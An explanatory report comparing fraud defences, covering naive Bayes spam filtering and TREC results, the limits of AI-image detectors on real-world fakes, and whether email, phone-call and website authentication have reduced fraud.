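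Identity checks burden small advertisers in particular. The company that Meta consulted quoted at least $20 per advertiser. That cost is negligible for a car maker, but if Meta passed it on, a florist who wanted to spend $50 on ads would pay at least 40 percent more. A platform could pay for the check itself, or delay it until an advertiser has spent a certain amount. That threshold would have to be low, because fraudsters could spend up to it unchecked with each new account.

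The harm from losing anonymity is harder to estimate. A women's refuge may want to advertise without publishing its address, and a dissident may fear that the government will demand the platform's records. Publishing every advertiser's name would endanger both. A platform can instead verify names privately and show the public only the country an advertisement comes from. This protects the refuge fairly well, but not a dissident whose government can compel the platform to hand over the name.

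If the checks applied only to people who pay for advertisements, ordinary users could still post anonymously, including a witness with a photograph of police violence. But the checks would also miss much of the fraud. Meta's staff estimated in December 2024 that users encountered 15 billion scam advertisements a day and 22 billion scam attempts that involved no advertising, such as fake dating profiles and free classified listings. The hacked account that cost Lavery C$40,000 belonged to a real person who would have passed any identity check.

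## Filtering by statistics: spam filters and AI-image detectors

Blocklists and sender reputation don't help much with a message from an unknown sender, so a mailbox provider also has to look at the message itself. A statistical filter does this by comparing the message with mail that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail.

Programmers wrote the rules for the first spam filters by hand. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, describes spending six months writing such rules. A rule that looked only for the word "click" caught 79.7 percent of the spam in Graham's collection but also flagged 1.2 percent of the good mail. The last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more good mail. Graham then used a program to work out which words distinguished spam from good mail. The code for bright red text, "ff0000", turned out to be as good a sign of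 spam as any pornographic term.

### Two piles of mail

In 1998 Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, had already treated the problem as one of probability. (One of them, Eric Horvitz, is also an author of Microsoft's 2026 study of image authentication.) Their filter uses Bayes' rule:

P(spam | words) = P(words | spam) × P(spam) / P(words)

The left side is the probability that a message is spam, given the words in it. P(words | spam) is hard to estimate because exactly the same set of words has rarely appeared in an earlier message. Naive Bayes therefore assumes that, within spam and within good mail, each word appears independently of the others. The filter can then estimate a probability for each word separately and multiply the results. The assumption is false, since "special" and "offer" often appear together, but the filter works well anyway.

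Graham's version takes five steps:

1. Collect about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 good ones.
2. Count how often each word appears in each pile.
3. Give each word a spam probability, *p* = (*b*/*B*) / (*b*/*B* + 2*g*/*G*), where *b* and *g* are its counts in the spam and good piles, and *B* and *G* are the numbers of messages in those piles. Doubling *g* makes the filter less likely to flag good mail. No word scores below 0.01 or above 0.99.
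4. Take the 15 words in a new message whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5, and combine them: P = *p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ / (*p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)).
5. Treat the message as spam if P is above 0.9.

A word that appears 80 times in the spam pile and 5 times in the good pile gets a probability of 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.0025), or 0.89.

Suppose Graham receives the message "Sorry, madam, very valuable investment". The calculation is easier to follow with odds. The filter starts by treating spam and good mail as equally likely, so the odds of spam are 1 to 1. It then multiplies the odds by *p* / (1 − *p*) for each word. The probabilities below come from Graham's own mail.

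| Word | Spam probability | Multiplies the odds of spam by |
|---|---|---|
| madam | 0.99 | 99 |
| investment | 0.857 | 6.0 |
| valuable | 0.823 | 4.7 |
| very | 0.148 | 0.17 |
| sorry | 0.082 | 0.09 |

The resulting odds of spam are about 43 to 1, or a probability of 97.7 percent, so the filter removes the message. Without "madam" the probability would be 30 percent, and the message would reach the inbox.

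Sahami and colleagues set a much higher threshold of 99.9 percent, because losing a good message is far worse than seeing a bad one. In addition to single words, their filter used about 35 phrases, such as "FREE!", and about 20 other clues, most of which they thought of in a short meeting. For example, junk mail almost never came from university addresses, and most of it arrived at night.

The filter was trained on 1,538 messages and tested on the 251 that arrived next. Using words alone, it caught 94.3 percent of the junk, and 97.1 percent of what it flagged was junk. With all the clues, it caught 98.3 percent and flagged no legitimate mail. The extra clues improved both figures, though the test was small.

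### Controlled tests and company figures

Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 with no false positives, but it was trained and tested on one programmer's mail. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of contests for search and sorting software, provided a fairer test. *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2006) reports how 53 filters performed on 318,482 messages.

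Each filter classified the messages one at a time, in order, and was given the correct answer before the next message arrived. For the public part of the test, the organisers used real email from the energy company Enron that federal investigators had released. They mixed in recent spam and altered it to look as if it had been sent to Enron's staff.

Every filter can catch more spam if it is allowed to lose more good mail. The best one missed about 1.8 percent of spam when set to lose 0.1 percent of good mail, and 9.9 percent when set to lose 0.01 percent. With 10,000 good messages and 10,000 spam messages, a user could lose 10 good messages and see about 180 spam messages, or lose one and see about 990. The weakest filter flagged 65 percent of good mail as spam.

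Rather than counting words, the winning filter compressed each message twice, once using patterns from the spam pile and once using patterns from the good pile, and chose the pile whose patterns made the message shorter. Common free filters also did well, though Cormack found that they performed "not nearly so well or nearly so poorly as reported elsewhere". A second article by Cormack, *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2007), found that the best and the typical filter had both improved and that spammers had not defeated filters that analysed message content.

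Mailbox providers also reported progress. Besides Microsoft's figure of 95 percent for Hotmail, the Federal Trade Commission cited AOL's announcement that customers had reported 75 percent less spam in their inboxes in 2004.

Google now claims that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam, malicious software and phishing, which is email that impersonates someone to steal passwords or money. If Gmail's figure and Hotmail's are comparable, the number of bad messages that get through has fallen from 50 in every 1,000 to less than one. Gmail blocks about 100 million phishing attempts a day, according to *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios* (Ramírez, 2026).

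With nearly 15 billion unwanted messages of all kinds arriving each day, a miss rate of 0.1 percent would let through about 15 million. Spread across Gmail's more than 2.5 billion users, that is about one spam message per person every six months. Many people would say they see more. Google can't count spam that neither its filters nor its users recognise, and it may not count advertising that people find annoying but once agreed to receive. Google's claim also doesn't include a false-positive rate. The TREC results show that this rate is needed to judge a filter, because one that blocked all mail would catch 100 percent of spam.

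### What the "report spam" button teaches a filter

A spam filter needs fresh examples, and the easiest source is the people reading the mail. Graham proposed two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam, so that everyone would train a different filter by clearing their own inbox. "Lisp", the name of a programming language, appeared often in Graham's good mail and never in his spam, so it worked almost like a password for getting past his filter. A spammer couldn't know which words had this effect for each recipient.

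Large providers instead pooled everyone's reports, so that one person's click could protect millions of others from the same campaign.

Users make mistakes when labelling email, mostly by missing spam. *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*, by Cormack and Lynam, describes a user, "Mr. X", who received 49,086 messages over eight months and reported the filter's errors to it. When the researchers rechecked the messages, they found 421 spam messages recorded as good and only 8 good ones recorded as spam. About 99 percent of the spam was correctly labelled. That was accurate enough to train a filter but not to test one, because a filter that correctly caught the 421 would have appeared to be making errors.

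Reports are less useful to a filter when they arrive late. In 2006 the TREC organisers repeated their test but withheld the correct answer for each message until the filter had judged roughly 1,000 more. They measured how often a filter would rate a random good message as more suspicious than a random spam message. For the leading filter on the public English collection, this error rate about tripled, from 0.054 percent to 0.167 percent, though the filter was still very good.

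A spam filter can work well with reports from only a few people if those reports cover the right messages. *TREC 2007 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack, 2007) describes a test in which filters could obtain the correct label for a limited number of messages. Sculley and Wachman, who competed that year, requested labels for the messages their filter was least able to classify. Their filter did nearly as well as one that received every label.

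### How spammers got around the filters

Spammers first tried to disguise suspicious words, for example by replacing the letter "o" with a zero. This gets past a fixed rule, but a filter that keeps learning soon treats the altered spelling as stronger evidence of spam than the original, because honest people don't write that way. According to SecurityWeek, spammers and fraudsters also used invisible characters, lookalike letters from other alphabets, and "keyword stuffing", which means adding innocent words.

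Keyword stuffing exploits the way naive Bayes combines word probabilities. "Continuation", a programming term, had a spam probability of 0.01 in Graham's mail, so adding it to the message about a valuable investment would divide the odds of spam by 99, lowering the probability from 97.7 to 30 percent. Most other recipients never discuss programming, so the word would have little effect on a filter trained on their mail.

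In 2023 Google gave Gmail's spam filter a new component for turning text into numbers, called RETVec, which is harder to fool with altered spellings than the one it replaced. Google (2023) reports that the change raised the spam detection rate by 38 percent and cut false positives by 19.4 percent. Google already claimed that Gmail blocked 99.9 percent of spam, so the 38 percent must describe this component alone.

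Other spammers put their sales pitch in a picture. A person can read it easily, but a filter that counts words finds almost none. The provider can use software to read the text in the picture, or judge the message by its sender, link and layout. In 2019 Gmail trained new filters on image-based messages, hidden content and mail from newly created domains. They caught an extra 100 million spam messages a day (Firstpost, 2019), or one for every 15 of Gmail's 1.5 billion users.

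Spammers can change their messages every day, so their contest with filters never ends. Google says that 63 percent of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next.

AI makes spam easier to vary. A language model can write each recipient a different message in fluent prose, without the repeated phrases and clumsy spelling that older filters relied on. In June 2026 Google sued a suspected Chinese cybercrime group, accusing it of using Google's Gemini model to help build spam messages, according to Claims Journal's *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says* (2026).

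A scam email still has to ask for something, however well AI writes it. Graham predicted in 2002 that filters would force spammers to send bland notes containing little more than a link, and that the link would identify the notes as spam. A provider can also check the domain's history and see how many other people received similar mail.

*Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) describes two AI models that Google has added to Gmail's filters. The first, a language model trained on spam and phishing, blocks 20 percent more spam than before and reviews 1,000 times as many user reports each day. The second uses hundreds of signals to select protections whenever a message is flagged as risky. In the first month of the 2024 holiday season, users reported 35 percent fewer scams reaching their inboxes than a year earlier. These figures come from Google, which gives no separate figure for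 AI-written scams, but they suggest that Gmail's filters kept up at a time when anyone could use AI to write a scam.

Gmail can filter spam without determining whether a person or a machine wrote the message, whereas most tools for catching deceptive images try to detect whether a person or a machine made the image.

### AI-image detectors on familiar and unfamiliar images

Like a spam filter, an AI-image detector learns from two sets of examples, in this case photographs and generated pictures. It looks for faint patterns that image generators leave in the fine detail of a picture. It doesn't need anyone to have marked the image, so Young and colleagues consider detectors the main defence against scammers who use open-weight models.

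They estimate that a good private detector could be about 95 percent accurate on images from familiar generators if nobody has tried to fool it, but they call this speculation based on Microsoft's own tests. They also cite research in which off-the-shelf detectors had a precision below 70 percent on difficult images, so more than three in ten of the images flagged as AI were real.

New generators are a problem because a detector has no examples of their images. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that tested for this by holding back the newest ones. The dataset contained 108,750 real images and 185,750 images from 42 generators. Contestants could train on 20 of the generators, all open-source, and the organisers kept leading commercial ones, such as Google's Nano Banana, for the later rounds. They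 also put half of the test images through up to five kinds of damage in a row, including blur, compression and an attack designed to erase watermarks.

One team in the contest combined two very large models and could check 2.21 images a second on a single high-end graphics processor. Six of those processors could check a million images a day, and a large platform could easily afford them.

Some detectors cope with new generators. *DailyBench* (2026) tested one called FPD, which was trained on images from the generator Qwen-Image. It was almost perfect on images from Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT-Image 2 when the files were lightly compressed. Under heavy compression, its accuracy was 82 percent on images from FLUX.2 and 74 percent on those from Stable Diffusion 3.5.

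Compression does so much damage because it discards the fine detail that detectors rely on. *Déjà VAE* (2026) found that resizing an image once and saving it again as a JPEG, or blurring it slightly, lowered trained detectors' scores by 19 to 27 points. A scammer could make these changes in seconds, but most images go through something similar without anyone trying to hide anything.

JPEG compression can also make it harder to detect AI-generated images that contain a lot of text, such as forged invoices. *TextRich* (2026) tested detectors on posters, screenshots and similar images from GPT-Image 2. The detector NPR did best on the original files, but JPEG compression harmed it more than the other kinds of processing in the test.

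Test collections can make detectors look better than they are. If most of the photographs are JPEG files and the AI images are in another format, a detector can score well by recognising the format. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found that one detector, implausibly, seemed to improve when the researchers heavily compressed the images. Half of the improvement disappeared when they first saved every image in the same way, and images from one old generator accounted for nearly all the rest.

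### Images that have fooled people

The most realistic test used pictures that had already circulated in public. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 AI-made or AI-edited images from news sites, fact-checkers and social media, and 638 real photographs of similar subjects. They tested 24 detectors, including general AI models that can answer questions about a picture.

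The results use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of AI images a detector catches and the share of real photographs it accepts. Random guessing scores 50 percent.

| Detector | AI images caught | Real photographs wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PE-518 (looks only for visual traces) | 22.8% | 1.7% | 60.6% |
| B-Free (looks only for visual traces) | 36.3% | 3.1% | 66.6% |
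| FakeVLM (language model trained for forensics) | 66.5% | 49.5% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (general model) | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% |

PE-518, which the researchers built, had averaged 95 percent on eight older tests. The ten detectors that look only for visual traces averaged 58 percent, not much better than guessing. At least three-quarters of all the detectors accepted the same 37 percent of the AI images as real, so using several at once would not have helped much with those images.

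General models did better partly because they could draw on facts about the world. When given a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, the Chinese model Kimi K3's answer included the fact that the sign had survived the wildfire. A claims handler checking a photo of a dented car door can't expect similar help. Some models also relied on captions and marks around the image. After the researchers cropped these out of 126 images, Gemini's catch rate on those images fell from 78 to 60 percent.

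Small edits were especially hard to detect. According to a Chinese newspaper, someone submitted one picture in the collection as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared. The edit had removed two parked vehicles from a real photograph, so nearly all of the picture was still genuine.

Detectors probably do somewhat worse on the collection than they would on average, because it consists largely of images convincing enough to attract attention. But a defence against fraud has to deal with convincing images. The collection also leaves out successful fakes that nobody has exposed, which may be even harder to detect.

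AI-image detectors can't learn from users' reports as spam filters do, because people can't reliably identify AI images by looking at them. To label each image, Yu and colleagues had to find a creator's admission, an original photograph or a published investigation. Developers therefore have to collect new examples slowly or generate them with whatever models they can obtain.

Attackers can also practise against a detector. Young and colleagues cite attacks that reduced the share of deepfakes caught to below 70 percent, and sometimes below 30 percent. In Microsoft's own experiments, attacks succeeded 41 percent of the time at first and 2 percent after the researchers trained the detector on the altered images. They expect this training to stop only less sophisticated attackers. They recommend giving access only to trusted partners, limiting the number of checks and never showing a confidence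 score, because an attacker can use the score to see whether each small change is helping.

### A perfect detector with the wrong target

Even a perfect AI-image detector would be a poor fraud filter for a platform. Suppose people upload 1,000,000 images, of which 300,000 are AI-made, and 5,000 of the AI-made images are fraudulent. The detector would flag all 300,000, but only 1.7 percent of them would be fraudulent. The rest would be images such as furniture advertisements, jokes and birthday cards.

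Suppose a platform runs a fraud filter on one million images, 5,000 of which are fraudulent. The filter catches 90 percent of the fraudulent images, or 4,500. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 995,000, it produces 9,950 false alarms, and 31 percent of its flags are correct. If it wrongly flags 0.1 percent, it produces 995 false alarms, and 82 percent of its flags are correct.

| Filter | Images flagged | Fraudulent images among them | Share of flags that are correct |
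|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect AI-image detector | 300,000 | 5,000 | 1.7% |
| AI-image detector with Gemini's rates | About 191,000 | 3,000 | 1.6% |
| Fraud filter, 1% false positives | 14,450 | 4,500 | 31% |
| Fraud filter, 0.1% false positives | 5,495 | 4,500 | 82% |

At 30 seconds per image, a moderator would need 2,500 hours to check the perfect detector's flags. Checking the better fraud filter's flags would take only 46 hours, but that filter misses 500 frauds.

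In general, if *f* is the fraudulent share of all images, *r* the share of frauds the filter catches and *q* its false-positive rate, the share of correct flags is

*rf* / (*rf* + *q*(1 − *f*)).

When fraud is rare, the false positive rate (*q*) affects the share of flagged items that are fraudulent far more than the catch rate (*r*) does. Raising the catch rate from 90 to 100 percent would increase that share only from 31 to 33 percent, while cutting false positives to a tenth would increase it to 82 percent.

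These rates are assumptions. The best TREC filter beat both on email, but it learned from messages that people had labelled correctly, and an image filter may not do as well.

AI origin is still useful evidence. In this example, the odds that a random image is fraudulent are 1 to 199, and learning that it is AI-made raises them to 1 to 59, a factor of about 3.4. The word "valuable" raised the odds of spam by more than that in Graham's filter, and nobody would delete an email just because it contained that word.

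### An image counterpart of the spam filter

A fraud filter for images should combine the kinds of evidence that spam filters combine. Most of that evidence concerns what surrounds the image. Take an advertisement in which a famous economist recommends an investment. The platform might know the following about it, with multipliers chosen only for illustration:

| Evidence | Multiplies the odds of fraud by |
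|---|---|
| The account is less than a week old | 5 |
| The link leads to a newly registered domain | 8 |
| The text promises a guaranteed return | 10 |
| The face matches a well-known person with no connection to the account | 4 |
| A detector or watermark shows that AI made the image | 3.4 |

This evidence raises the probability of fraud from 0.5 percent (odds of 1 to 199) to about 96 percent. Without the last row it is still 89 percent, so the filter would remain useful if the scammer removed the watermark and fooled the detector. By contrast, if a furniture shop's ten-year advertising history divides the odds by 5, its AI-generated image of a living room has a 0.3 percent probability of being fraudulent.

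Adding up these clues as if they were independent would exaggerate the result, because scammers often open an account and register a domain in the same week. A modern filter can learn which clues tend to appear together, but it needs examples of confirmed fraud, which platforms could get from banks, police and the people who lost money.

Complaints about deceptive images tend to come late, but they can still protect other people. Once the platform has confirmed a fraud, it can search other advertisements for the same face, wording, phone number or destination, so the filter doesn't have to recognise the new picture. But the TREC test suggests that the delay will make the filter less accurate.

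Gmail's second AI model is a working filter that weighs many signals, although it filters email rather than images. It also deals with a similar fraud, fake celebrity endorsements, which Wen lists among the three most common scams of the 2024 holiday season. The 35 percent fall in reported scams covers the period when Gmail was fighting these endorsements. Taiwan's automatic scanning of advertisements is closer to an image filter, but its ministry's figures combine the effects of scanning, verification and fines.

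### Private messages and single targets

However, much fraud happens where these signals are scarce. A romance scammer may send generated photographs to one person over several weeks. The messages contain no link, nobody else sees them, and the victim has no complaint until the money is gone. If the service uses end-to-end encryption, it can't inspect the pictures on its servers.

Even when messages are encrypted, the service still knows how old an account is and how many strangers it has contacted. A filter on the recipient's phone could also check a message after the phone has decrypted it, without sending it to the company. Google is adding warnings about scam messages to Android with its Gemini model, according to *Android will use Gemini to warn you about scammy messages* (Moon, 2026). These warnings may catch a script that scammers use on thousands of people, but they will be less effective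 against a scammer who has studied one victim.

A false insurance claim is often a single event too, with one photograph and no earlier complaints. But AI origin is much stronger evidence here than on a social network, because honest customers have little reason to send their insurer a generated picture. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are false and all 50 use AI images. A detector with Gemini's rates from the WildAIGC-Bench test would flag 30 of the false claims and about 15 honest ones. Two-thirds of its flags would be correct, compared with 1.6 percent at the same rates on the social network.

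That advantage depends on honest photographs being free of AI, which is becoming less true. Young and colleagues expect phone software to alter most pictures with AI to some degree, and think it will be hard to tell cosmetic changes from dishonest ones. If the detector flagged 10 percent of honest claims for this reason, 95 honest customers would be wrongly suspected and only 24 percent of the flags would be correct.

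The detector would also miss 20 of the false claims. Young and colleagues warn that people trust a good detector most, so its misses do the most damage. Graham noticed a similar danger with spam: people with a very good filter stop checking their spam folder, so they never find a good message that lands there. An insurer can guard against this by sending assessors to a random sample of the claims the detector accepts, which would also show how many frauds it is missing.

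## Checking whether authentication reduces fraud: phone calls, web padlocks and email today

Most large senders now authenticate their email because Gmail and Yahoo require it, but that doesn't show that email users lose less money to fraud. Email fraud figures are part of the evidence on whether authentication reduces fraud. Two similar systems provide more: American phone companies sign calls, and browsers check websites' certificates.

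### Spam and fraud in today's email

Spam made up 44.99 percent of the world's email in 2025, according to the security company Kaspersky (2026). MessageLabs reported 73 percent in 2004, although the two companies counted different mail. Little spam reaches an inbox. If a provider receives 45 spam messages for every 55 legitimate ones and stops 99.9 percent of the spam, as Google says Gmail does, about one message in 1,200 in the inbox is spam. If the provider stops 98 percent, roughly the rate of the best filter in the 2005 TREC test, about one in 62 is spam.

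Fraud losses have kept rising. SecurityWeek reports that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received just over a million complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion, 26 percent more than in 2024. Much of that money went to investment frauds, many of which never involve email. The category that depends most on email is business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier and persuades an employee to send money. IC3 (2026) counted 24,768 complaints about it, and CyberScoop reports losses of almost $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint.

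Phishing and spoofing drew far more complaints, 191,561, but are not on IC3's list of the ten costliest crimes. The tenth cost $282 million, so phishing losses averaged at most about $1,500 per complaint. That figure probably understates the harm, because a stolen password is often the first step in a fraud that the victim reports as a different crime.

The trend did not improve in 2026. *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), from APWG, an industry group that collects reports of phishing, counted 1.07 million phishing sites between April and June, 10 percent more than in the previous quarter. Fortra, a security company and APWG member, recorded 88 percent more attempts to obtain wire transfers through business email compromise. The attackers requested an average of $61,732.

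### Phishing that passes DMARC

The security company Darktrace analysed 17.8 million phishing emails and found that 62 percent passed DMARC, according to Security Magazine's *62% of phishing emails can bypass DMARC verification checks* (2024). Darktrace sells a product meant to catch what DMARC misses, but the figure is believable because messages from look-alike domains and hijacked accounts pass. Criminals seem to want such accounts. Webmail and other online software became the most common target of phishing sites in the second quarter of 2026, with 29 percent of attacks, and a stolen webmail password lets a criminal send authenticated email from someone else's address.

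The 62 percent doesn't measure how well DMARC works, though. Suppose criminals send 100 phishing emails, of which 50 forge a bank's domain and fail DMARC, and 50 come from look-alike domains and pass. If the criminals give up on 40 of the forgeries because of "reject" policies, 50 of the remaining 60 emails pass. The share that passes has risen from 50 to 83 percent even though the criminals send 40 percent fewer phishing emails.

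There is some evidence of such a fall. BetaNews' *Less than eight percent of top domains implement the toughest DMARC protection* describes an industry report in which the share of phishing emails accepted in the United States dropped from 68.8 percent in 2023 to 14.2 percent. Countries with strict DMARC mandates saw the largest reductions. But Gmail also improved its filters after 2023, so the drop can't all be attributed to authentication. Many domains can still be forged. Valimail found in 2026 that 78 percent had a DMARC record, but only 42 percent had a policy requesting that receivers quarantine or reject mail that failed the check.

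Targeted fraud doesn't need to forge much. Scripted Sparrow, the most active gang in Fortra's data, sends a company an invoice for executive coaching with a fake exchange of messages between the coaching firm and one of the company's executives. Authentication can't show whether a conversation quoted in an email took place. Other criminals open with an ordinary business enquiry and send the phishing link only after the victim replies, so the first message contains nothing for a filter to catch.

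### Signing phone calls

A caller could long display almost any number on the recipient's phone, much as a spammer could write anything in the "From:" line. Congress passed a law against this in 2019, and since 2021 American phone companies have had to sign calls under a system called STIR/SHAKEN. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor*, a 2026 proposal for stricter rules from the telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, explains the process (FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) is the fullest account of its faults as well):

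1. The carrier that puts the call onto the network decides how much it knows about the caller and gives the call a grade of A, B or C.
2. It signs a short record that contains the caller's number, the grade and the carrier's own name.
3. The record travels with the call through any carriers in between.
4. The recipient's carrier fetches the public key, checks the signature and can use the result when it decides whether to connect, label or block the call.

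An A means the carrier knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but hasn't verified that right. A C usually means it has no relationship with the caller, for instance because the call came from abroad. The carrier is vouching for a customer who pays it, whereas a domain's owner signs its own email.

The results depend on what one counts. NCLC's *Scam Robocalls* (2022) reports estimates from the call-blocking company YouMail that Americans received 58.5 billion automated calls, or robocalls, in 2019 and 45.9 billion in 2020. They received 48.7 billion in the 12 months to July 2026, according to ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one-year high in July* (2026). That is 17 percent below 2019 but 6 percent above 2020. The last full year before the rule was 2020, but the pandemic may have held calls down that year.

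Many robocalls are lawful, such as pharmacy reminders. *Ringing in Our Fears 2025*, a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG, found that telemarketing and suspected scam calls averaged 2.14 billion a month in 2024 and 2.56 billion a month in the first nine months of 2025 (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025). There were 2.13 billion such calls in July 2026.

Complaints about unwanted calls have fallen by almost half since 2021. The FTC's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025) shows 5.0 million in the fiscal year that ended in September 2021, 3.1 million the next year, 2.1 million in 2024 and 2.6 million in 2025. The steepest fall came just after the signing rule took effect. But YouMail's estimates don't show a comparable fall in calls, so people may have become less likely to complain, or blocking may have stopped more calls from reaching them. All major phone companies now offer call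 blocking to at least some customers, and several firms told the FTC that its daily list of reported numbers had improved their blocking. Reported losses to scams that began with a phone call rose 16 percent between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025.

Nobody knows how many scam calls there would have been without signatures. It is fairly clear, however, that signing has not made them rare.

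### Why scam calls get an A

According to data that the identity company Numeracle gave the FCC, 48 percent of illegal calls carried an A-level attestation. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that falsely displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A-level or B-level attestation.

Some of these signatures were false. In 2024 the FCC found that the carrier Lingo Telecom had given an A to 3,978 calls that displayed a forged number and played an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. Lingo had relied only on its customer's assurance that it had the right to use the numbers. Other signatures were probably correct, because a scammer who obtains a real number doesn't need to forge one. In December 2025 the FCC complained that robocallers were getting around its protections through internet phone companies with access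 to numbers, so it tightened the rules for those companies (FCC, 2025).

An A is still weak evidence in a caller's favour. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), based on traffic from hundreds of phone companies that use its software, found that 1.6 percent of calls with an A were robocalls, compared with 7.8 percent of those with a C. A carrier can use the rating as one signal among many, but trusting every A or blocking every C would be foolish.

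Carriers also cannot refuse unsigned calls, because too many legitimate calls arrive unsigned. In August 2026, only 54.8 percent of calls were signed when they reached the recipient's carrier, the highest share TransNexus had recorded. STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based phone networks, and a call can lose its signature if it crosses an older one. The call analytics company TNS found that 85 percent of traffic between the largest carriers was signed in 2025, but only 17.5 percent between smaller ones.

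Murray and colleagues found that 44 percent of 9,242 registered phone companies said they had fully installed the system, down from 47 percent a year earlier. Two well-known companies, Breezeline and Vyve, changed their reported status from "complete" to "no implementation", and each said it didn't control the necessary equipment. The fall may partly reflect more honest answers, since the FCC had just introduced a $10,000 penalty for false ones.

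Carriers also earn more when they carry more calls, so a carrier that is careless about scammers profits from their calls. One company told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80 percent of the illegal calls it had analysed, and 45 for 90 percent, so the offenders are few enough to find. In TransNexus' figures for August 2026, the ten carriers with the highest proportion of robocalls gave an A, the highest attestation level, to 71 percent of the calls they signed.

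STI-GA, the industry body that grants carriers the right to sign calls, has rarely revoked that right over false grades. STI-GA (2026) reports that in 2025 it revoked the rights of 99 carriers for not paying their fees and 99 for not supplying the data used to calculate those fees. Only seven faced revocation after the FCC had removed them from its own register. STI-GA told the FCC that it had never permanently revoked a carrier's rights on its own initiative for any reason other than fees or data. It had confronted some carriers over false grades, but they corrected the problem and kept or regained their rights.

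The FCC has been tougher, ordering other phone companies in August 2025 to stop taking calls from 1,203 companies with deficient filings. But STI-GA observed that some companies removed from the register quickly filed again, and others had a second registration under the name of an affiliate or owner.

STI-GA replies that it never meant signatures to be a "silver bullet", and that they help investigators trace a call faster because each signature names the carrier that signed the call. This is an advantage over email spam in 2004, when investigators often couldn't identify anyone. Faster tracing will reduce fraud only if somebody uses the carrier's name to take action. In May 2026 the FCC proposed that carriers vet the companies whose calls they accept, that STI-GA permanently remove companies that break the rules, and that carriers refuse unsigned calls on internet-based networks.

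### What the padlock meant

For years, web browsers showed a padlock beside the address of any site with a valid certificate. The padlock meant that the browser had an encrypted connection to the domain in the address bar, so nobody in between could read or change the traffic. It didn't identify who ran the site. A fraudster who owns bank-alerts.example can get a certificate for it as easily as a bank can for bank.example.

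Many people took the padlock as a sign that the site itself was safe. Google redesigned the icon in 2016 to reduce the confusion, but in 2021 it found that only 11 percent of participants in a study understood the icon's precise meaning. Vumetric's *Google Chrome will lose the “lock” icon for HTTPS-secured sites* (2023) quotes Google as saying the misunderstanding was "not harmless", because nearly all phishing sites had a padlock too. The FBI had already warned people in 2019 not to trust a site just because it had the icon, according to iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*. Google announced in Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) that it would retire the padlock, and Chrome replaced it that September with a neutral symbol that opens the site's settings.

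People also failed to notice when the padlock was missing. In a 2007 study by Schechter and colleagues, participants did not react as experts recommended when the signs of a secure connection were missing, even when their own passwords were at risk.

Encryption itself succeeded, because it protects people who have never heard of it. The browser checks the certificate and interrupts the user only if the check fails. Since 2018, Chrome has also marked unencrypted pages as "Not secure", a warning that became reasonable once most honest sites had certificates.

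People can make the same mistake with a visible Content Credentials mark, since AI-generated pictures can carry it too. Someone who sees the mark on an investment advertisement and doesn't open the details may take it as approval of the investment.

The 11 percent figure is a strict measure, since someone can have only a vague idea of encryption and still use a website sensibly. Provenance data also contain facts that most readers can understand, such as the name of a newspaper. A platform would do better to display "Published by the New York Times" or "Made with AI" than a general badge. It should check the signature itself and warn people when the check fails. It can't yet put a warning like Chrome's "Not secure" label on unsigned images, because nearly every genuine photograph would get one.

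### What authentication needs in order to cut fraud

The three channels differ on four points that seem to decide the outcome:

| | Bulk email to Gmail and Yahoo | American phone calls | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nearly all honest senders authenticate? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can the receiver refuse what fails? | Yes | Only in part, because many honest calls are unsigned | Yes, the browser can warn or block |
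| Is a replacement identity costly? | Fairly, because a new domain has no good record | No | No |
| Does anyone answer for vouching for a fraudster? | The domain's owner, through its reputation | The carrier, but rarely in practice | No, because certificates vouch only for the domain |

When nearly everything is signed, a missing signature is suspicious, but that isn't enough to prevent fraud, because nearly all websites have certificates, including fraudulent ones. The receiver also needs to be free to refuse something that passes, as mailbox providers have always been with authenticated mail. The FCC has asked whether it should one day prohibit carriers from blocking calls with an A. That would keep carriers from blocking honest callers by mistake, but they would also have to deliver calls with a false A.

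How much a new identity has to cost depends on what the fraud earns. An offender will keep replacing blocked identities as long as

*n* × *p* × *v* > *c*,

where *n* is the number of people an identity reaches before someone blocks it, *p* the share who pay, *v* the amount each one brings in and *c* the cost of the next identity. In the Storm botnet study, a million accepted messages earned the spammer about $16.50. A domain blocked after 10,000 messages would therefore have earned 17 cents, less than the price of a new one. Now take a business fraud that asks for $61,732, and suppose that one message in a thousand succeeds. A domain that delivers a single message before it is blocked earns $62 on average, and one that delivers 100 earns over $6,000.

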